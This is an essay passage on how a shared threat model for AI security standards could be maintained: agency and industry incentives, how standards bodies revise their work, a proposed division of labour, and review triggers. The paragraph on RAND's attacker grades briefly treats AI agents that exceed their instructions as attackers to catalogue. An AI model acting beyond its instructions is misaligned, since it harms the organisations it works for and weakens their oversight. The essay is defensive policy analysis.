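An intelligence agency may know about a flaw because it exploits it. The WannaCry ransomware of 2017 spread with a tool that the NSA had developed and kept secret until someone leaked it. Such an agency has a reason to leave its own methods out of a public threat model. It may also have an honest reason for silence, because a detailed warning could reveal how it learned about an attack. And any agency funded to counter a threat has some incentive to make it sound large.

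If an agency keeps its evidence secret, outsiders could still check its judgement if it published predictions. Suppose it made ten separate forecasts about attacks in the coming year, each with 80% confidence, and only three came true. If its confidence had been justified, a result that bad or worse would happen about once in 1,200 times. Readers could then give less weight to the agency's next warning without seeing its evidence. This wouldn't work for attacks that nobody detects, but it would cover ransomware, stolen passwords and most of the other attacks that C faces.

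A large company's interests may lead it to exaggerate or play down the attacker. Suppose a rule based on a strong attacker costs every AI supplier $5 million a year. Organisation A would spend 2.5% of its $200 million security budget on it, while B would need ten times its $500,000 budget. A could support the rule as responsible policy while it drove a competitor out of the market. But if the rule covered A's own model weights, where moving from SL3 to SL4 would slow its research, A might argue that the rule should assume a weaker attacker. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who long took part in standard-setting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies also save money if a standard resembles what they already do.

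These companies should be involved because nobody else sees most of the attacks on frontier models, but it would be better if they supplied evidence and others interpreted it. Both Gekker et al. and Banerjee and Aarne recommend an information sharing and analysis centre for AI, like those for finance, energy and healthcare. Members would report attacks under agreed confidentiality rules, and governments would share intelligence in return.

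Such a centre would help its members much more than it would help C, unless it also had to publish something. It could release yearly counts of attacks by grade of attacker, without naming victims. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, even a count could reveal a victim's identity, so the centre might have to combine several years or delay the figures. The figures would then be less useful for spotting sudden changes, but still much better than the present record, which comes from leaks and court cases.

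### How existing bodies revise their work

Under Common Criteria, chip makers, testing laboratories and government certification agencies meet regularly to discuss new attacks on smartcards. They agree how many points each attack scores and whether laboratories must test for it. The scoring rules are public, but the group keeps the detailed attack methods confidential. If somebody finds an easier way to carry out an attack, a new version of a card may fail even though an earlier version passed.

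A closed group can still miss things. In 2017, researchers led by a Czech university found that chips certified under Common Criteria had been generating weak encryption keys for years, and Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards. Members of the smartcard community knew more about chip attacks than almost anyone, but they needed outsiders to find the flaw.

| Body | Who decides | How often | What usually prompts a change |
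|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria smartcard groups | Certification agencies, laboratories and manufacturers, by agreement | Regular meetings | A new or cheaper attack |
| Essential Eight | ASD | No fixed interval; major changes in 2021 and 2023 | Incidents, intelligence, test results and feedback |
| MITRE ATLAS | MITRE staff, using outside contributions | Often several times a year | A new technique or a documented case |
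| NIST | NIST staff, after public comment | Months for small changes, years for full revisions | Comments, new technology and government orders |
| ETSI's European Standards | A committee drafts and national organisations vote | When the committee opens new work | Members' proposals or a policy need |

ASD can change the Essential Eight quickly because it doesn't need anyone's consent. In 2021 it rewrote the levels around attackers' methods, and in 2023 it tightened the deadlines for installing urgent updates. MITRE can add an attack to ATLAS even faster, partly because ATLAS is a catalogue that nobody has to comply with, so a new entry doesn't force firms to buy anything.

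NIST updates some of its standards much faster than others. It took more than five years to replace the 2021 version of SP 800-172, its requirements for defending against advanced attackers. But in 2025 it expanded its main catalogue with controls on software updates within three months of a presidential order. Many users don't want constant changes, though. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists the profile's stability over time among the main themes that participants raised in January.

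ETSI took about eight months to turn its AI specification into a European Standard, which is quick for a text that national organisations must approve. At the rate AISI measured in February 2026, the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete would more than triple in that time. ETSI would therefore struggle to keep a description of attackers current within the standard, but it could refer to a separate document that somebody else updates.

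### A divided arrangement

Setting and updating a shared threat model raises three kinds of question, and different groups are good at answering each. How strong attackers are is a factual question, how much risk to accept is a political one, and which measures a small firm can manage is a practical one.

A small permanent staff of editors, at a research institute or an agency like NIST, could maintain one public catalogue of attackers. Each entry would describe the attacker's skill, staff, time, money, access and AI tools, and state how sure the editors are and what kind of evidence they have. Intelligence agencies from several countries, companies and members of the public could all submit evidence, but the editors would decide. RAND's five grades would be a good first draft, provided the editors described insiders separately and added AI agents that exceed their instructions.

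Regulators would then choose the grade for each kind of asset and publish their reasons. A health regulator might decide that any program connected to more than ten hospitals has to be defended against OC3, a rule that would cover Organisation B. The regulator would be answerable for that choice in a way that a standards committee isn't.

Profiles would turn each grade into a list of measures for a particular kind of organisation. Small firms should help to write theirs and be paid for it. Paying 40 firms £2,000 each to try out a draft would cost £80,000. If 15 of their technicians couldn't finish the work in the expected time, the drafters would have to simplify the work or give more of it to suppliers.

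Certain events would start a review automatically:

- An open-weight model completes a recognised test that previously needed a more capable attacker.
- Two unconnected victims confirm an attack by someone whom the catalogue describes as too weak to carry it out.
- Attackers typically exploit serious flaws sooner than the standard's deadline for installing updates.
- Two years pass without a review.

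A review wouldn't have to change anything, but the editors would have to publish their conclusion within, say, 30 days.

The first of these events has already happened. Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step network attack in results published in July 2026. In response, the editors might have raised the skill they expect from an OC1 amateur inside a weakly defended network, and left the amateur's servers and starting access unchanged.

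Regulators would then have checked their chosen levels. Organisation A already plans for OC4, so its level would not change. C would also stay at OC2, but more people could now carry out that kind of attack, so its profile might recommend an earlier limit on which folders one login can open. A firm that had chosen OC1 to save money would have the most to reconsider. This suggests that a review could be quick and leave most organisations with little extra work.

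### Objections to dividing the work

A single agency would be simpler. ASD already describes the attackers, defines the levels and writes the measures, so it is clearly responsible for any errors. With three groups, the editors, the regulator and the profile's writers could blame one another after a breach. The EU has divided the work on its AI standards between the Commission and the standards bodies, and the results are late. For ordinary office networks in a country that trusts its agency, ASD's approach may well be better. It would be harder to extend to frontier AI companies that operate in many countries, since a French or Brazilian regulator may not want an Australian or American intelligence agency to decide which states count as attackers. If three groups do share the work, naming one responsible body and one deadline for each decision would reduce the confusion but not remove it.

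A public catalogue can describe how much money and skill criminals have without helping them much, because they already know this, though some security specialists will worry about publishing it. A list of attacks that nobody can yet detect would be more dangerous, and the editors could keep that part confidential for a time, as the smartcard groups do.

Regulators might also choose weak levels under pressure from industry, but outsiders could at least see that a published level was low. If a regulator required frontier developers to plan only for OC2, journalists and rival governments could compare that with the catalogue, which they could not do if the standard required only "proportionate" protection.

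Frequent changes would cost small firms money. If 100,000 firms each had to pay a technician for five hours at £60 an hour, a single revision would cost them

100,000 × 5 × £60 = £30 million.

Whoever maintains the profiles should therefore release changes for small firms together once a year, unless attackers are already exploiting a gap. Suppliers could make many of the changes through safer default settings. Some firms would then have an outdated profile for a few months, which seems acceptable when attackers change gradually.

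Secret attacks are a harder problem because they wouldn't trigger a public review. If an agency learns that a state has found a new way to steal model weights, it should be able to start a review without publishing its evidence. But the agency could also use that power to push through rules for its own reasons. One safeguard would be to let any resulting change to the threat model lapse after 12 months unless the agency publishes a summary of the evidence or a second country's agency confirms it. Some changes based on genuine warnings would then lapse too early, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much one trusts the agencies.

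Facts are also harder to separate from political choices than the arrangement implies. Evidence alone can't settle whether to count a friendly government, or a company's own chief executive, as a possible attacker. The editors would have to make some of these choices, and could at most list the contested ones and let regulators overrule them in public.

The arrangement could begin with a trial. ETSI could add an optional scale of attackers to its planned guide to assessing compliance with EN 304 223, ask 40 small firms and a few large developers to use the scale for a year, and compare the levels they chose. If most firms of the same kind picked the same level and could explain why, regulators would have a reasonable starting point. If their choices varied widely, the descriptions of the levels would need more work before anyone made them compulsory.
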